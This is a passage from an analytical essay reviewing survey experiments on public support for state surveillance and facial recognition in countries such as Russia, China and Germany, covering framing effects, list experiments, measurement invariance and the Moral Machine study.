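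Government supporters and right-wing voters reacted to the justification no differently from other people, although Antoine had expected it to work best on them. Reactions depended much more on the country. In liberal democracies such as Sweden and Norway, people were far more favourable to the surveillance when it came with a justification than when it didn't. In Hungary, India and Turkey, which score lower on an expert index of liberal democracy, people were on average less favourable when it came with one. Antoine's explanation is that "national security" suggests protection from foreign enemies in a democracy, but action against the government's critics in a more autocratic state.

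If that is right, the same phrase has opposite effects in different countries, and a pollster can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount everywhere. But the study can't establish this, because every respondent answered both questions in the same order, with no random assignment, and the questions differ in more than the justification. One is about online messages, while the other is about any kind of information, collected secretly. Antoine argues that these differences probably make the effect of the justification look smaller than it is, but they could also explain the reversal. People in Hungary, India and Turkey may object more to secret files than to e-mail monitoring, in which case the reference to national security made no difference.

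The WVS would allow a rough check, since two of its three surveillance questions cover almost the same practices without mentioning security. If Turks are also less favourable to secret collection than to e-mail monitoring in the WVS, Antoine's result can be explained without a special reaction to the mention of security. The samples and years differ, but the comparison would help separate the effect of the justification from that of the practice.

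In *Public Support for State Surveillance*, Ziller and Helbling (2021) described a plan for stricter surveillance laws, including facial recognition, to people in Germany, France, Spain and the UK, and randomly varied what else they read. Some read how many terrorist attacks their country had suffered recently (for Germany, four attacks with 15 deaths since mid-2016). This information raised support in every country, by between 0.26 and 0.48 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the answers are spread). Reading that experts had found the data storage insecure lowered support in every country, by between 0.19 and 0.37 standard deviations. Averaged over all versions, support ranged only from 54 percent in Germany to 60 percent in the UK.

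Telling people that the measures would affect all citizens hardly changed their support, presumably because most had already assumed this. Telling them that the measures would affect only potential criminals raised support in all four countries. A station operator would mislead people by describing its cameras this way. Although only people on the police list should trigger an alert, the software has to scan every face to find them, which is what critics like Schwarzbeck object to. Any support gained from that description wouldn't show that people accept the actual system.

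### Adding a use: the platform that punishes protesters

Karpa and Rochlitz (2024), in *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, compared five countries by asking people about an imaginary state data platform that would store information on every citizen to make dealing with the government easier. The state could also link this information with other data, such as camera footage, to find and prosecute people who "violate law and order".

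The researchers randomly assigned respondents to four groups. A control group received no example of such a violation. The other three read or heard that the state could temporarily ban someone from public transport. One group's example was breaking a playground bench, another's was taking part in an unauthorised protest, and the third group got both. Everyone then said whether they would approve of the platform.

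| Country | Survey method | Approval without an example (percent) | Effect of the protest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Online | 74.8 | Significant fall |
| Russia | Telephone | 70.1 | Fall to 45.9 percent |
| Turkey | Online | 66.7 | Significant fall |
| Germany | Online | 65.9 | Significant fall |
| United States | Online | 45.9 | Smaller fall, not significant |

The protest example reduced Russian approval by 24.2 percentage points, about a third of its original level. That drop is almost as large as the 28.9-point gap between Estonia, the most approving country, and the United States, the least approving. The other four countries are within 8.9 points of each other when the United States is excluded, so a developer who ranked them by approval would be relying on differences much smaller than the effect of one example on Russian answers.

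The drop looks less dramatic on the four-point answer scale, where the Russian average fell by 8.8 percent, which Karpa and Rochlitz call a small to medium effect. A quarter of the respondents moving one step, from "would rather approve" to "would rather not approve", would produce a fall of about that size. The example may therefore have moved many people with mild views from approval to disapproval, rather than turning enthusiasts into opponents. Such small shifts can change the headline percentage a lot because it counts only whether people approve.

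Russia's place in the table is also uncertain because of the survey method. The Russian percentages include people who didn't know or didn't answer in the total, while the online surveys didn't offer that option. If 5 percent of Russians had given no answer, approval among the rest would have been about 74 percent, almost the same as in Estonia. People may also be more careful with a telephone interviewer than with an online form. These problems affect comparisons between Russia and the other countries far more than the comparison between Russian groups, who all took part by telephone.

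Karpa and Rochlitz take Russia's middling approval rate as a sign that Russians hid their opinions no more than other people did. This is weak evidence because nobody knows what the rate would have been if everyone had felt free to speak. The fall in approval after the protest example is more persuasive. Many people stopped approving even though, in October 2022, the Russian state treated practically every protest against it as unauthorised, which gave frightened respondents good reason to keep approving.

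The American result doesn't fit the pattern as well. Karpa and Rochlitz found that Americans aged 60 and over were more favourable to the platform if it could punish protesters, which partly cancelled the fall in support among others. They looked for an explanation after seeing the overall result, so this finding needs a fresh test. Still, the same fact can lead one person to oppose a system and another to support it.

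Approval fell least in the United States, where it was already lowest, so the protest example probably narrowed the gap between the countries. Some of the original gap may therefore reflect what people think of when they hear about a state database. Perhaps Americans think of misuse without prompting, while Estonians think of shorter queues. Karpa and Rochlitz instead suggest a cultural explanation, that Americans particularly emphasize freedom. The two explanations have different consequences for national adaptation, because more information would remove a difference in what comes to mind but not a difference in values.

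The most puzzling result comes from the Russians who heard both examples. The broken bench alone lowered approval slightly, from 70.1 to 67.3 percent, but adding it to the protest example raised approval from 45.9 to 59.6 percent. Karpa and Rochlitz think the bench may have eased people's worry that the platform was mainly for political repression. It is reasonable for respondents to infer the platform's purpose from the examples, since people usually take an example as typical. But this means a pollster can change their impression of that purpose just by choosing which true examples to give.

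Karpa and Rochlitz also found that people who trusted public services tended to be more favourable to the platform. In Russia, people who got their news mainly from state-controlled media also tended to be more favourable, whichever version they heard. The protest example affected them too, and its effect on them wasn't clearly different from its effect on others.

### Experiments in China

*Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) surveyed 750 students at three Chinese universities about the social credit systems that Kostka had also studied. Some students read about a system punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident, some read about a system punishing a citizen who had criticised the government, and some read about both. SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a summary from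 a Stanford University research centre, puts the students' average support at 7.5 out of 10. Learning about the repressive use lowered support by 12 percent, to about 6.6, while learning about the drunk driver did not raise it.

That asymmetry suggests that new information changed the students' answers. People shouldn't change their minds when they hear something they already know, and Chinese students already knew the official case for social credit. Xu and colleagues examined 646 reports in the three most important state media outlets, and according to SCCEI only 2.8 percent were negative. Just one of these mentioned political repression, in a single sentence. At least ten local governments did have rules for punishing petitioners and protesters through their social credit systems.

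The information had a stronger effect on students who relied only on state media, perhaps because it was newer to them. Karpa and Rochlitz found no such difference in Russia. In a separate survey of 2,028 Chinese internet users, support was higher among those who knew about social credit through state media. The students were at elite universities, so the 12 percent is not an estimate for the Chinese public. Even the better-informed students were favourable on average.

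Xu, Krueger and colleagues (2025), in *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system*, varied both the tone of the description and the behaviour that the system monitored. Their 1,600 respondents in China were less supportive after reading a description in the style of Western media than after one in the style of Chinese media, but only if the system monitored social rather than financial behaviour. People seem to have reacted to critical language when they had reason to worry about the system, which suggests that their answers do not simply follow the wording.

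Information has a much smaller effect on answers about cameras in public places, which are more relevant to the station. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, ran two online experiments in China with 2,133 people in total, mostly young internet users. Everyone read about the benefits of digital surveillance for public safety and pandemic control. Some also read that the state used it to monitor the population, to suppress dissent, or both. The examples came from Chinese state media reports that officials had used pandemic health codes to stop people from withdrawing their money from banks, and had used cameras to monitor property owners who were defending their rights.

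On a scale from 1 to 4, average support was about 3.35 for cameras in public places such as streets and subway stations, 2.7 for tracking the location of smartphones and 2.2 for analysing what people do on them. Learning about both monitoring and repression reduced support for the public cameras by only about 4 percent, and support for location tracking by more than twice as much. Support depended far more on the form of surveillance than on whether people had read about repression, and both samples ranked the four forms in the same order. Chen and Zhan's results are a good reason not to apply the 24-point drop in Russia to cameras at a Chinese station.

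The Chinese results may differ from the Russian ones partly because Karpa and Rochlitz told people that the platform itself could punish protesters, while Chen and Zhan described past abuses and then asked about surveillance in general. Some Chinese respondents will also have known about the abuses already, since state media had reported them.

Guo and Kostka (2025), in *Knowing Is Disturbing*, tested whether feeling personally affected matters. In the summer of 2023 they told 4,507 people in China a story about a fictional citizen called Xiao Zhang. In one version, Xiao Zhang learns from a friend that cameras in places such as high-speed train stations record everyone's movements and faces. In another, Xiao Zhang discovers that the authorities are recording his or her own payments, journeys and private chats. Other versions added censorship. The researchers then asked how respondents would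 feel in Xiao Zhang's position, and what they thought of the state's digital practices in their own lives.

Respondents judged the surveillance more negatively after reading about it, and the personal monitoring had about twice the effect of the public cameras. These effects were clearest when respondents imagined themselves as Xiao Zhang. When they gave their opinion of the real policies, the effects were much weaker and mostly not statistically significant, and those answers were also 4.9 percent more positive on average.

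Guo and Kostka suggest that respondents may have been more careful when criticising actual policy, or may have found ways to justify a situation they have to live with. A simpler possibility is that many people didn't think Xiao Zhang's story applied to them. In interviews before the experiment, one person said that only criminals would mind surveillance, and another saw no difference between being watched by cameras and by people on the street. Someone who thinks this way can feel sorry for Xiao Zhang without changing their mind about the cameras at their own station.

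The information also changed attitudes largely by changing people's feelings. Guo and Kostka estimate that 40 to 80 percent of the change in attitudes came from a loss of positive feelings such as happiness and security, and only 3 to 10 percent from stronger negative feelings. The estimate assumes that nothing else influenced both feelings and attitudes, which the experiment couldn't guarantee. A change that comes from feelings can still be rational, because a person who discovers that officials are reading their messages has good reason to feel less secure and to think worse of the policy.

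### Which answer should a developer follow?

Suppose a developer has a high approval rate from a plain question and a lower one from a question that mentions political repression. A sceptic would use neither, because people who change their answers so easily have no real attitude to follow. This is probably true of some respondents. Many people have never thought about a state data platform but will give an opinion if a pollster demands one, much as participants in an experiment on driving dilemmas will choose an option if they have to.

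These experiments don't support the general conclusion that people's answers are arbitrary, because none of them compared two equivalent descriptions. The changes in support also make sense. Support falls when people learn of a danger, rises when they learn of a threat that surveillance might prevent, and hardly moves when they read what they already knew. Chen and Zhan's respondents distinguished cameras from smartphone monitoring regardless of what they had read. People with no attitudes wouldn't produce such a regular pattern.

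A more attractive view is that the informed answer is the real one. An *informed preference* is what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly, and many philosophers consider it a better guide to someone's good than what they want now. Similarly, in medicine, a patient's consent to an operation counts for little if the surgeon withheld a serious risk. The same seems true of a passenger's acceptance of facial recognition if nobody mentioned who might be on the list.

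There is no clear point at which survey respondents count as "informed." The Russians who heard about both the bench and the protest had more information than those who heard only about the protest, and their approval was 13.7 points higher. Researchers could add the number of kidnapped children found, then the number of people wrongly stopped, and approval might rise with the first and fall with the second. Ziller and Helbling's figures on terrorist attacks were as relevant as any warning about misuse, but they moved opinion in the opposite direction. Facts also do not correct adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to limited options.

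These experiments are also a poor substitute for real deliberation. Respondents typically read a few sentences and answered within minutes, without discussing the issue with anyone. Guo and Kostka acknowledge that their experiment can't show whether the changes last. A developer who wanted to know what Germans or Chinese people would think after a month of open debate would have to estimate it, and the model would then be following that estimate rather than an attitude any survey had measured.

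Most of the results are best explained as real opinions about different things. Russians approved of a platform that catches unspecified lawbreakers and were much less keen on one that punishes protesters, but these are different platforms, so the answers don't contradict each other. The same is true of a social credit system that monitors debts and one that monitors social behaviour. This explanation also fits the country rankings that change with the question, since people who judge a private system and a government system differently may be consistent.

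The developer can therefore look for survey answers about the system that the operator will actually build. If the police can put protesters on the station's list, approval of a system for finding kidnapped children is irrelevant. A survey that warns of punished protesters is equally misleading if the law effectively keeps protesters off that list.

The explanation doesn't justify a true framing effect, where only the words change. It also requires someone to know how the state will use the system, which supporters and opponents may dispute. A German minister can promise that the cameras will be used only to find dangerous people, and a critic can reply that later governments will use them to find other people too. A description of the system can't present both predictions as facts.

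### Who may choose the facts

Asking a short question without background information doesn't make a poll neutral, because respondents then rely on what they have already heard, and somebody chose that too. A Chinese respondent who follows only state media would answer a plain question about social credit based on years of reports that almost never mention repression. A developer who treats that answer as neutral lets the government choose which facts inform it.

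When a survey gives people facts before asking their opinion, whoever chooses the facts can influence the answers. If an American or European company decides that Chinese respondents need to hear about repression before their opinion counts, critics can fairly ask why it doesn't also tell Germans about crimes that facial recognition might have solved. Otherwise, the company would be correcting public opinion in one country while accepting it in another. A railway or a police force has an obvious interest in the result. Academic researchers have less at stake, but they still choose which examples to test.

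Any honest description should say how often the software errs, who can be on the list, how long the operator keeps the data and who can see it. Both supporters and opponents need these facts. Including past abuses and solved crimes is harder to defend, because choosing which ones to mention can favor one side. One fair procedure would let each side choose its strongest facts, have a third party check them, and give respondents both sets. The pollster could then publish the results with each set alone and with both together. For the Russian platform, the pollster would report approval of between 46 and 70 percent, depending on what people had heard. To give a model a single figure for Russia, someone would have to decide which of those conditions to use.

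That procedure also works only in countries where both sides can speak. If the state censors one side, pollsters may be unable to ask the question safely, and the people most likely to supply the missing facts may be in prison or abroad.

Wording also matters when AI models answer questions about facial recognition. A model that always mentions missing children first, or never mentions that a watchlist can grow, may affect what its users think. If enough people use it, a later survey will partly measure the effect of the model's descriptions. A developer who then adapts the model to that survey will be treating this effect as the country's independent opinion.

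## Whether answers from different countries can be compared

A developer could avoid most wording problems by giving people in Germany and China the same honest, carefully translated description of the station. The acceptance rates might still differ for reasons unrelated to what people think of the cameras. People in one country may be more afraid to object, or may understand the question or the answer scale differently. Even if the rates were comparable, they would be averages, which may not match the views of the person a model is talking to.

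### Fear and how to measure it

Preference falsification means giving a safe or approved answer instead of one's real opinion. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that the sensitivity of a question distorts someone's answer only when four conditions hold. The respondent must have in mind a person or body that might care about the answer, such as the interviewer, a relative or the state. The respondent must also believe that this person or body could find out the answer, have an idea of which answer it prefers, and expect bad consequences, from embarrassment to prison, for giving a different one.

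All four could easily be true of someone in China who fills in an online questionnaire about state cameras, whereas most Germans have little reason to fear consequences for their answers. People who believe that the state reads everything online will also expect it to read the survey, so those who worry most about surveillance may be the most likely to hide their opposition to it.

A *list experiment* estimates support for a sensitive statement without any respondent revealing a view on it. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups. One group sees a list of, say, four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "The government should be allowed to scan faces at stations." Everyone reports how many of the statements they agree with, but not which ones. The estimate is then a subtraction:

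support = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

If the averages are 2.9 and 2.3, the difference is 0.6, so about 60 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement. If 75 percent agree when an interviewer asks them directly, the extra 15 points are an estimate of preference falsification.

*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on dishonest survey answers, explains that the method assumes that the sensitive statement does not change how people respond to the harmless ones, and that people count truthfully. The harmless statements also need to be chosen carefully, because anyone who agrees with all five statements reveals their view on the sensitive one.

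### List experiments in China and Russia

Most list experiments in authoritarian countries concern leaders and governments. The table compares their estimates with direct answers from the same surveys.

| Country and date | Subject | Direct question (percent) | List estimate (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2012–13 | Trust in the central government | 92 | 88 |
| China, 2018 | Trust in the central government | 90 | 77 |
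| China, 2018 | Trust in local government | 72 | 67 |
| China, 2018 | Removing the presidential term limit | 60 | 37 |
| China, 2020 | Support for Xi Jinping's leadership | About 95 | 65 to 70 |
| China, 2020 | China's system of government is best | 85 to 89 | Just over 50 |
| Russia, January 2015 | Support for Vladimir Putin | 86 | 81 |
| Russia, March 2021 | Support for Vladimir Putin | 63 | 40 to 44 |
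| Russia, March 2021 | Support for Fidel Castro | 56 | 34 |

The 2020 figures for China come from two online surveys of about 2,000 people each, with quotas for age, gender, income and province. Support for the ruling Communist Party was mostly above 90 percent when people were asked directly, but estimates from list experiments ranged from 50 to 70 percent. By the list estimate, nearly 40 percent of people would not join a protest because they feared repression. When asked directly, only 8 percent of those unwilling to protest gave fear as their reason.

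The researchers regard 50 to 70 percent as an upper limit on real support. The list estimate was highest for the statement that named Xi and lowest for the one about the system. This could mean that some people remained cautious even with the list, or that people like Xi more than the system.

Other studies of China found smaller gaps. The oldest result in the table comes from a list experiment by the political scientist Wenfang Tang, which was part of the WVS, and it differs from the direct answers by only 4 points. Critics object that some of Tang's harmless statements were easy to check, such as one about attending a sports match once a week. They add that people in face-to-face interviews sometimes count on their fingers, which would let the interviewer see which statements they agree with.

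Nicholson and Huang (2023), in *Making the List*, surveyed 1,602 Chinese internet users in the spring of 2018, shortly after China abolished its presidential term limit. They conclude that a majority trusts the central government, even after allowing for exaggeration, but they found no such majority for removing the term limit. The gap between direct and indirect answers was about 5 points for local government, 14 for the central government and 23 for the term limit, so no single correction for fear would fit all three questions, even within one survey. Fear may not be the only cause of these gaps. People who generally adjust their behaviour to make a good impression exaggerated their trust in the central government more than others did, which suggests that some of them were being polite.

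Robinson and Tannenberg (2018) ran four list experiments in an online survey for *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* and found gaps of 16 to 22 points in China. They warn that comparisons between democracies and autocracies may be biased if people in one type of country hide their opinions more. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* gives corrected figures for 21 studies in authoritarian settings, where people overstated their support by an average of 14.2 points. The 50 percent range for a new setting is 4.5 to 23.9 points, so about half of all settings should fall outside it.

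### When the list itself causes the gap

In Russia, the method at first seemed to confirm the polls. In *Is Putin's popularity real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) asked one group how many of three politicians they supported, and asked another group the same question with Putin added to the list. In January 2015, the averages were 1.11 and 1.92. The difference of 0.81 puts Putin's support at 81 percent, close to the 86 percent who said they supported him when asked directly.

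*Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023), by the same researchers, reports much larger gaps. Before concluding that Russians had become more frightened, the researchers ran "placebo" lists with figures nobody in Russia has reason to lie about, such as Castro, the late Cuban leader. In March 2021, the list estimate for Castro was 22 points below the direct one, and for Putin it was 19 or 23 points below, depending on the list. That June, the list estimate for the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev was also 22 points below the direct one.

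Russians were probably not as afraid to criticise Castro as they were to criticise Putin. Frye and colleagues think a more likely explanation for the gap is *artificial deflation*, a tendency to undercount when a list gets longer. On balance, they judge that Putin was roughly as popular as the polls suggested. But the lists showed almost no gap for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. If people undercounted him too, his real support was higher than the polls suggested.

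These placebo results make the Chinese gaps harder to interpret. A gap of 20 points or more can appear even when respondents are not afraid, so researchers need a placebo list in the same survey to measure how much of the gap is preference falsification. They also cannot assume that the Chinese lists undercounted, because another team found overcounting in a Russian online survey, and most of the Chinese experiments were online.

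List experiments are also very imprecise, since only half the respondents see the sensitive statement and the harmless statements add noise to their answers. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment would need about 28,000 respondents to match the precision of a direct question to 2,000. In Nicholson and Huang's survey, the list experiment's 95 percent confidence interval for trust in the central government runs from 56 to 97 percent. That range includes the 90 percent who expressed trust when asked directly, so this result alone doesn't rule out that nearly everyone answered honestly.

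Comparing two groups takes even more people. A list experiment with 2,000 respondents in total has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in support between two groups only if the difference is larger than 20 points. With 1,000 people in each country, it would probably miss the 13-point gap between China and Germany on government use of facial recognition.

The best way to test a survey method is to compare its results with official records of what the respondents did. Bursztyn and colleagues know of only two such tests of list experiments, and direct questions were more accurate in both. In a study of tax evasion by Ugandan firms, the list experiment had a false positive rate of about 18 percent, compared with 5 percent for direct questions, apparently because respondents misunderstood the task. In a study of voter turnout, many people seem to have given a plausible number without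 really counting. Neither study was about opinions of a repressive government, a subject on which direct questions may be much less accurate.

### Fear and questions about surveillance

Very little of this research concerns surveillance. The main exception is Goldstein-Greenwood's *A Multilevel Analysis* (2021), a master's thesis that uses WVS data from 47 countries. In some WVS interviews, another person was close enough to follow the answers. The thesis finds tentative evidence linking the privacy of an interview to how much opposition to government surveillance people express. It also finds a link with how readily they admit to lacking confidence in the courts and the government.

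Bystanders weren't randomly assigned, so people whose relatives stay in the room may hold different views anyway, though the thesis adjusts for the most plausible differences. A listening relative is also far less threatening than the state. If a relative's presence still affects answers, the same WVS question may measure slightly different things in countries where interviews are usually private and countries where they usually aren't.

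A rougher sign of fear is how often people avoid a question. In earlier waves of the WVS, people in authoritarian countries declined to assess their government only slightly more often than people in democracies, after an adjustment for how often they skipped harmless questions. China was among the clearest exceptions. But people may also skip a question because they don't understand it. *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) compares several studies of China and finds that poorer and less educated people tend to refuse to answer, while richer and better educated people tend to give false answers.

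A plausible amount of fear could account for the whole gap between China and Germany in acceptance of government facial recognition. Subtracting 14 points would reduce the Chinese figure from 51 to 37 percent, just below Germany's 38. But it isn't legitimate to subtract 14 points from every authoritarian country's acceptance rate, because people may be much less afraid to criticise cameras than the Communist Party. The 29-point gap on facial recognition in general is harder to explain by fear, since it is larger than most estimates of preference falsification and the question doesn't mention the government.

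Researchers can't apply a separate correction to each type of person either, because studies disagree about whether the old or the young, for instance, are more likely to hide their views. Fear can also distort the apparent reasons for an opinion. Li and colleagues found that Chinese people who benefited from new welfare programmes reported more trust in local officials when asked directly, but in list data the link disappeared or even reversed. The link between trusting the government and accepting surveillance could be similarly distorted, since a cautious person will exaggerate both.

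### Whether the question means the same thing

People in different countries may understand the same question differently, even when they answer honestly. "Facial recognition" may suggest a station gate to someone in Shijiazhuang and a police database to someone in Berlin. People also differ in what researchers call *response styles*. Some tend to agree with whatever an interviewer proposes, and some avoid the ends of a scale.

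These habits can affect answers to the WVS question about video surveillance. Suppose that 60 percent of people in each of two countries think the government should have the right to use cameras. If half of those supporters choose "definitely" in one country and a third do in the other, the "definitely" share will be 30 percent in the first and 20 percent in the second. That gap would come only from how emphatically people answer. Adding the "probably" answers would remove it, but wouldn't help if people in one country were more inclined to agree whatever the question.

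People may also judge themselves against those around them. A German who says they are "relaxed" about cameras may mean relaxed for a German, and could be more worried than a Chinese person who gives the same answer. This affects questions about feelings more than questions about what a government should be allowed to do, which is one advantage of the WVS wording.

*Measurement invariance* is the condition that a question measures the same attitude in the same way in every country compared. Researchers usually test it with several questions that are supposed to reflect one attitude, using this model for each question:

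answer = starting point + slope × attitude + error

The slope is how strongly the answer reflects the attitude, and the starting point is the answer expected from a person whose attitude is at zero. The same questions must first group together in every country. If the slopes also match across countries, researchers can compare how the attitude relates to other things, such as age. Comparing national averages also requires the starting points to match.

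Two countries could have the same general tolerance of surveillance, but in one of them the secret police used to read people's letters. People there might score e-mail monitoring 0.6 points lower on a four-point scale, but answer the other two WVS questions the same way as people in the other country. Their average across the three questions would be 0.2 points lower, and a developer would wrongly conclude that they dislike surveillance in general. Their objection to e-mail monitoring is real, but it has no bearing on cameras at a station. The example is plausible, since Jin and colleagues found that different factors explain support for cameras and for internet monitoring.

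The test needs several questions about the same attitude, so researchers can't apply it to a single item such as "do you accept or oppose the use of facial recognition technology?" They would have to use another method to find out whether people in different countries understand that question in the same way, such as interviewing respondents about what they had in mind.

### The dispute over failed tests

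Broad WVS scales often do badly in these tests. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (2016), the sociologist Maksim Rudnev recalls trying to test the survey's index of self-expression values, which covers topics such as the importance of personal autonomy. The countries differed so much that his statistical models failed to reach a solution.

Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, who developed much of the theory behind these WVS scales, think such failures matter far less than most methodologists believe. *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2015) argues that a pattern among national averages can be real even if it doesn't appear among individuals. Welzel and Inglehart therefore judge an index by how it relates to things outside the survey. If a national average varies with a country's institutions as theory predicts, they argue, it must be measuring something real.

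*Non-invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2023) offers a mathematical reason why tests fail. Answer scales have a top and a bottom, and when a country's average is close to either end, there is little room for the answers to vary together. For example, in a nationally representative 2018 survey in China, about 82 percent of people supported camera surveillance and about 53 percent supported collecting intelligence on everyone in the country. Even if everyone who supported intelligence collection also supported cameras, the correlation between the two answers could be no higher than about 0.5. In a country where half the people supported each, it could reach 1. The test might therefore find a difference between the two countries even if everyone understood the questions in the same way.

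In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. One disagreement is about what an index is. Most researchers treat answers as symptoms of an underlying attitude, like a cough and a fever caused by an infection, so the answers should rise and fall together. Welzel and colleagues treat a values index more like the cost of a basket of groceries, which is meaningful even if bread and milk prices move independently. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel and colleagues don't justify this choice sufficiently or discuss its disadvantages. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert defended their position in *Against the Mainstream* (2023), repeating that the failures result from differences in national averages.

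The point about closed scales seems right but incomplete. A failed test doesn't prove that people understood the questions differently, but a developer still needs positive evidence that they understood them in the same way. One could reasonably treat tolerance of surveillance as a basket, by counting how many powers people would grant their government. The items would still have to be the same everywhere, just as a price comparison fails if "bread" means a loaf in one shop and a slice in another.

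Welzel and Inglehart's defence is also weaker for surveillance than for values in general, because it relies on strong links between national averages and outside facts. *Attitudes Towards Science, Technology, and Surveillance in 49 Countries* found weak links between support for surveillance and both democracy and economic growth. Even a convincing pattern across dozens of countries would not show that a gap of 13 or 29 points between two of them is accurate.

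### How much of the difference lies between countries

Suppose these problems were solved and the four-country survey's figures were accurate, so that 67 percent of Chinese people and 38 percent of Germans accept facial recognition. How well could a model predict a user's view of it from their country?

One way to answer is to split the total variance, a measure of how much people's answers differ, into variance between national averages and variance among people in the same country. The *between-country share* is the variance between national averages divided by the total. It would be 100 percent if everyone within each country gave the same answer but answers differed between countries, and zero if all the national averages were the same.

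In a sample with equal numbers of Chinese and German respondents, scored 1 if they accept facial recognition and 0 if they don't, the overall average would be 0.525. Each country's average is 0.145 away from that, so the variance between the countries is 0.145², or about 0.021. The total variance of a yes-or-no answer is the share who accept multiplied by the share who don't, which is 0.525 × 0.475, or about 0.249. Dividing 0.021 by 0.249 shows that about 8 percent of the variance is between the countries. The other 92 percent is among people in the same country.

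The same calculation for other results in the survey, and for the WVS question on cameras, gives even smaller shares.

| Answer | Countries | Between-country share (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts facial recognition in general | China and Germany | 8.4 |
| Accepts facial recognition in general | China, Germany, UK and US | 4.3 |
| Accepts government use of facial recognition | China and Germany | 1.7 |
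| Firm yes to video surveillance (WVS) | China, Germany, UK and US | 2.8 |

The share could be higher among more varied countries. In the 29-country study of e-mail monitoring and secret data collection, differences between people and between countries together made up about 45 percent of the variation in answers, so countries alone must account for less than that. The other 55 percent or so was between the two answers each person gave, partly because the questions differed and partly because survey answers are noisy.

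The difference between countries can matter even when the between-country share is small. In a referendum, facial recognition would win by a landslide with 67 percent of the vote and clearly lose with 38 percent. The share is low partly because yes-or-no answers vary so much within any divided population. Even if acceptance were 80 percent in one country and 20 percent in the other, the share would be only 36 percent.

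Sharing a nationality makes two people only modestly more likely to agree on whether to accept facial recognition. A randomly chosen Chinese person and a randomly chosen German give the same answer about 46 percent of the time (0.67 × 0.38 + 0.33 × 0.62), compared with about 53 percent for two Germans and 56 percent for two Chinese people.

Differences within a country can be larger than those between countries. In England and Wales, support for police facial recognition was 51 points higher among people who trusted the police completely than among those who didn't trust them at all. Some differences within countries also recur from one country to another. The Technology Policy Institute's *Privacy Preferences Differ by Gender and Age, But Not by Income* reports that how much people value their privacy varied with gender and age, but not consistently with income, and that this was generally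 true in each country surveyed. People of the same age and gender in different countries may therefore have more similar views on privacy than people of different ages and genders in the same country.

### What a national average can tell a model

Before a user has expressed any views, a model could use the national average as a first guess. If it predicted that every Chinese user accepts facial recognition and every German user doesn't, it would be correct about 65 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent if it made the same prediction for everyone. For government use of the technology, which matters more at the station, taking country into account would raise accuracy only from 55.5 to 56.5 percent.

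Anything relevant that a user says may be more informative than the user's country. Suppose a German user makes a remark that supporters of facial recognition are 3.3 times as likely to make as other people. The chance that this user accepts the technology then rises from 38 to about 67 percent, the same as for a Chinese user who has said nothing.

National averages are more useful for predicting how a crowd will react. If the survey figures applied to passengers, a station with 100,000 passengers a day would have about 62,000 who don't accept facial recognition in Germany and 33,000 in China, including those who are neutral. An operator could use these numbers to decide how many staffed gates to keep open or to estimate complaints, but couldn't use them to tell which passengers object.

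## What the Moral Machine measured

Asking people to choose between two outcomes avoids some problems with comparing survey answers across countries. Respondents don't have to interpret a word like "acceptable", and an emphatic answer counts the same as a hesitant one. The largest study of this kind is the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars that MIT researchers launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports on 39.61 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Its results are the best-known evidence that public attitudes about whom a machine should save differ between countries.

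### How the game worked

In each round, the brakes of a self-driving car fail. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. The player sees a picture of both outcomes, can open a written description, and answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one outcome. Each group has one to five characters, drawn from 20 that include a baby, an elderly woman, a male executive, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. Players can't decline to choose or have the car choose at random.

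The researchers varied nine factors. Six describe the groups: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three describe the situation: whether the car has to swerve to save a group, whether the people in danger are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

Each session had 13 dilemmas, with two on each of the six group factors and one that was entirely random. The software set the three situational factors at random in every dilemma. Apart from the entirely random ones, about 26 million dilemmas were possible, so almost nobody saw the same one twice. With so many players, the researchers could still estimate each factor's influence separately.

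Awad and colleagues admit that the dilemmas were unrealistic in one important way. Who everyone was and who would die were always certain, whereas a real car would have to estimate both.

### From choices to a single number

The main quantity in the study is the average change in the probability of being spared when one attribute changes, which the researchers call the average marginal component effect (AMCE). For age, it is:

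AMCE = how often players spare the younger group − how often they spare the older group

The average covers all combinations of the other factors. Suppose players face 200 dilemmas between a child and an elderly person. In 100 of them the child is crossing legally and the elderly person is jaywalking, and in the other 100 the roles are reversed. Players save the child in 90 of the first 100 and 60 of the second 100. That makes 150 of 200 cases (75 percent) for the child and 50 (25 percent) for the elderly person, so the AMCE for age is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50.

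The same choices also show how much the law mattered to players. They saved the person crossing legally in 90 + 40 = 130 cases (65 percent) and the jaywalker in 70 (35 percent), which gives an AMCE of 0.30. Age mattered more than the law in this example, because players usually saved the child even when the child was jaywalking.

The actual results, as Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list them, were as follows.

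| Preference for sparing | AMCE |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| The young over the old | 0.49 |
| People crossing legally over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 |
| The fit over the less fit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Whoever survives if the car stays on course | 0.06 |

The figure for status comes only from dilemmas between executives and homeless people.

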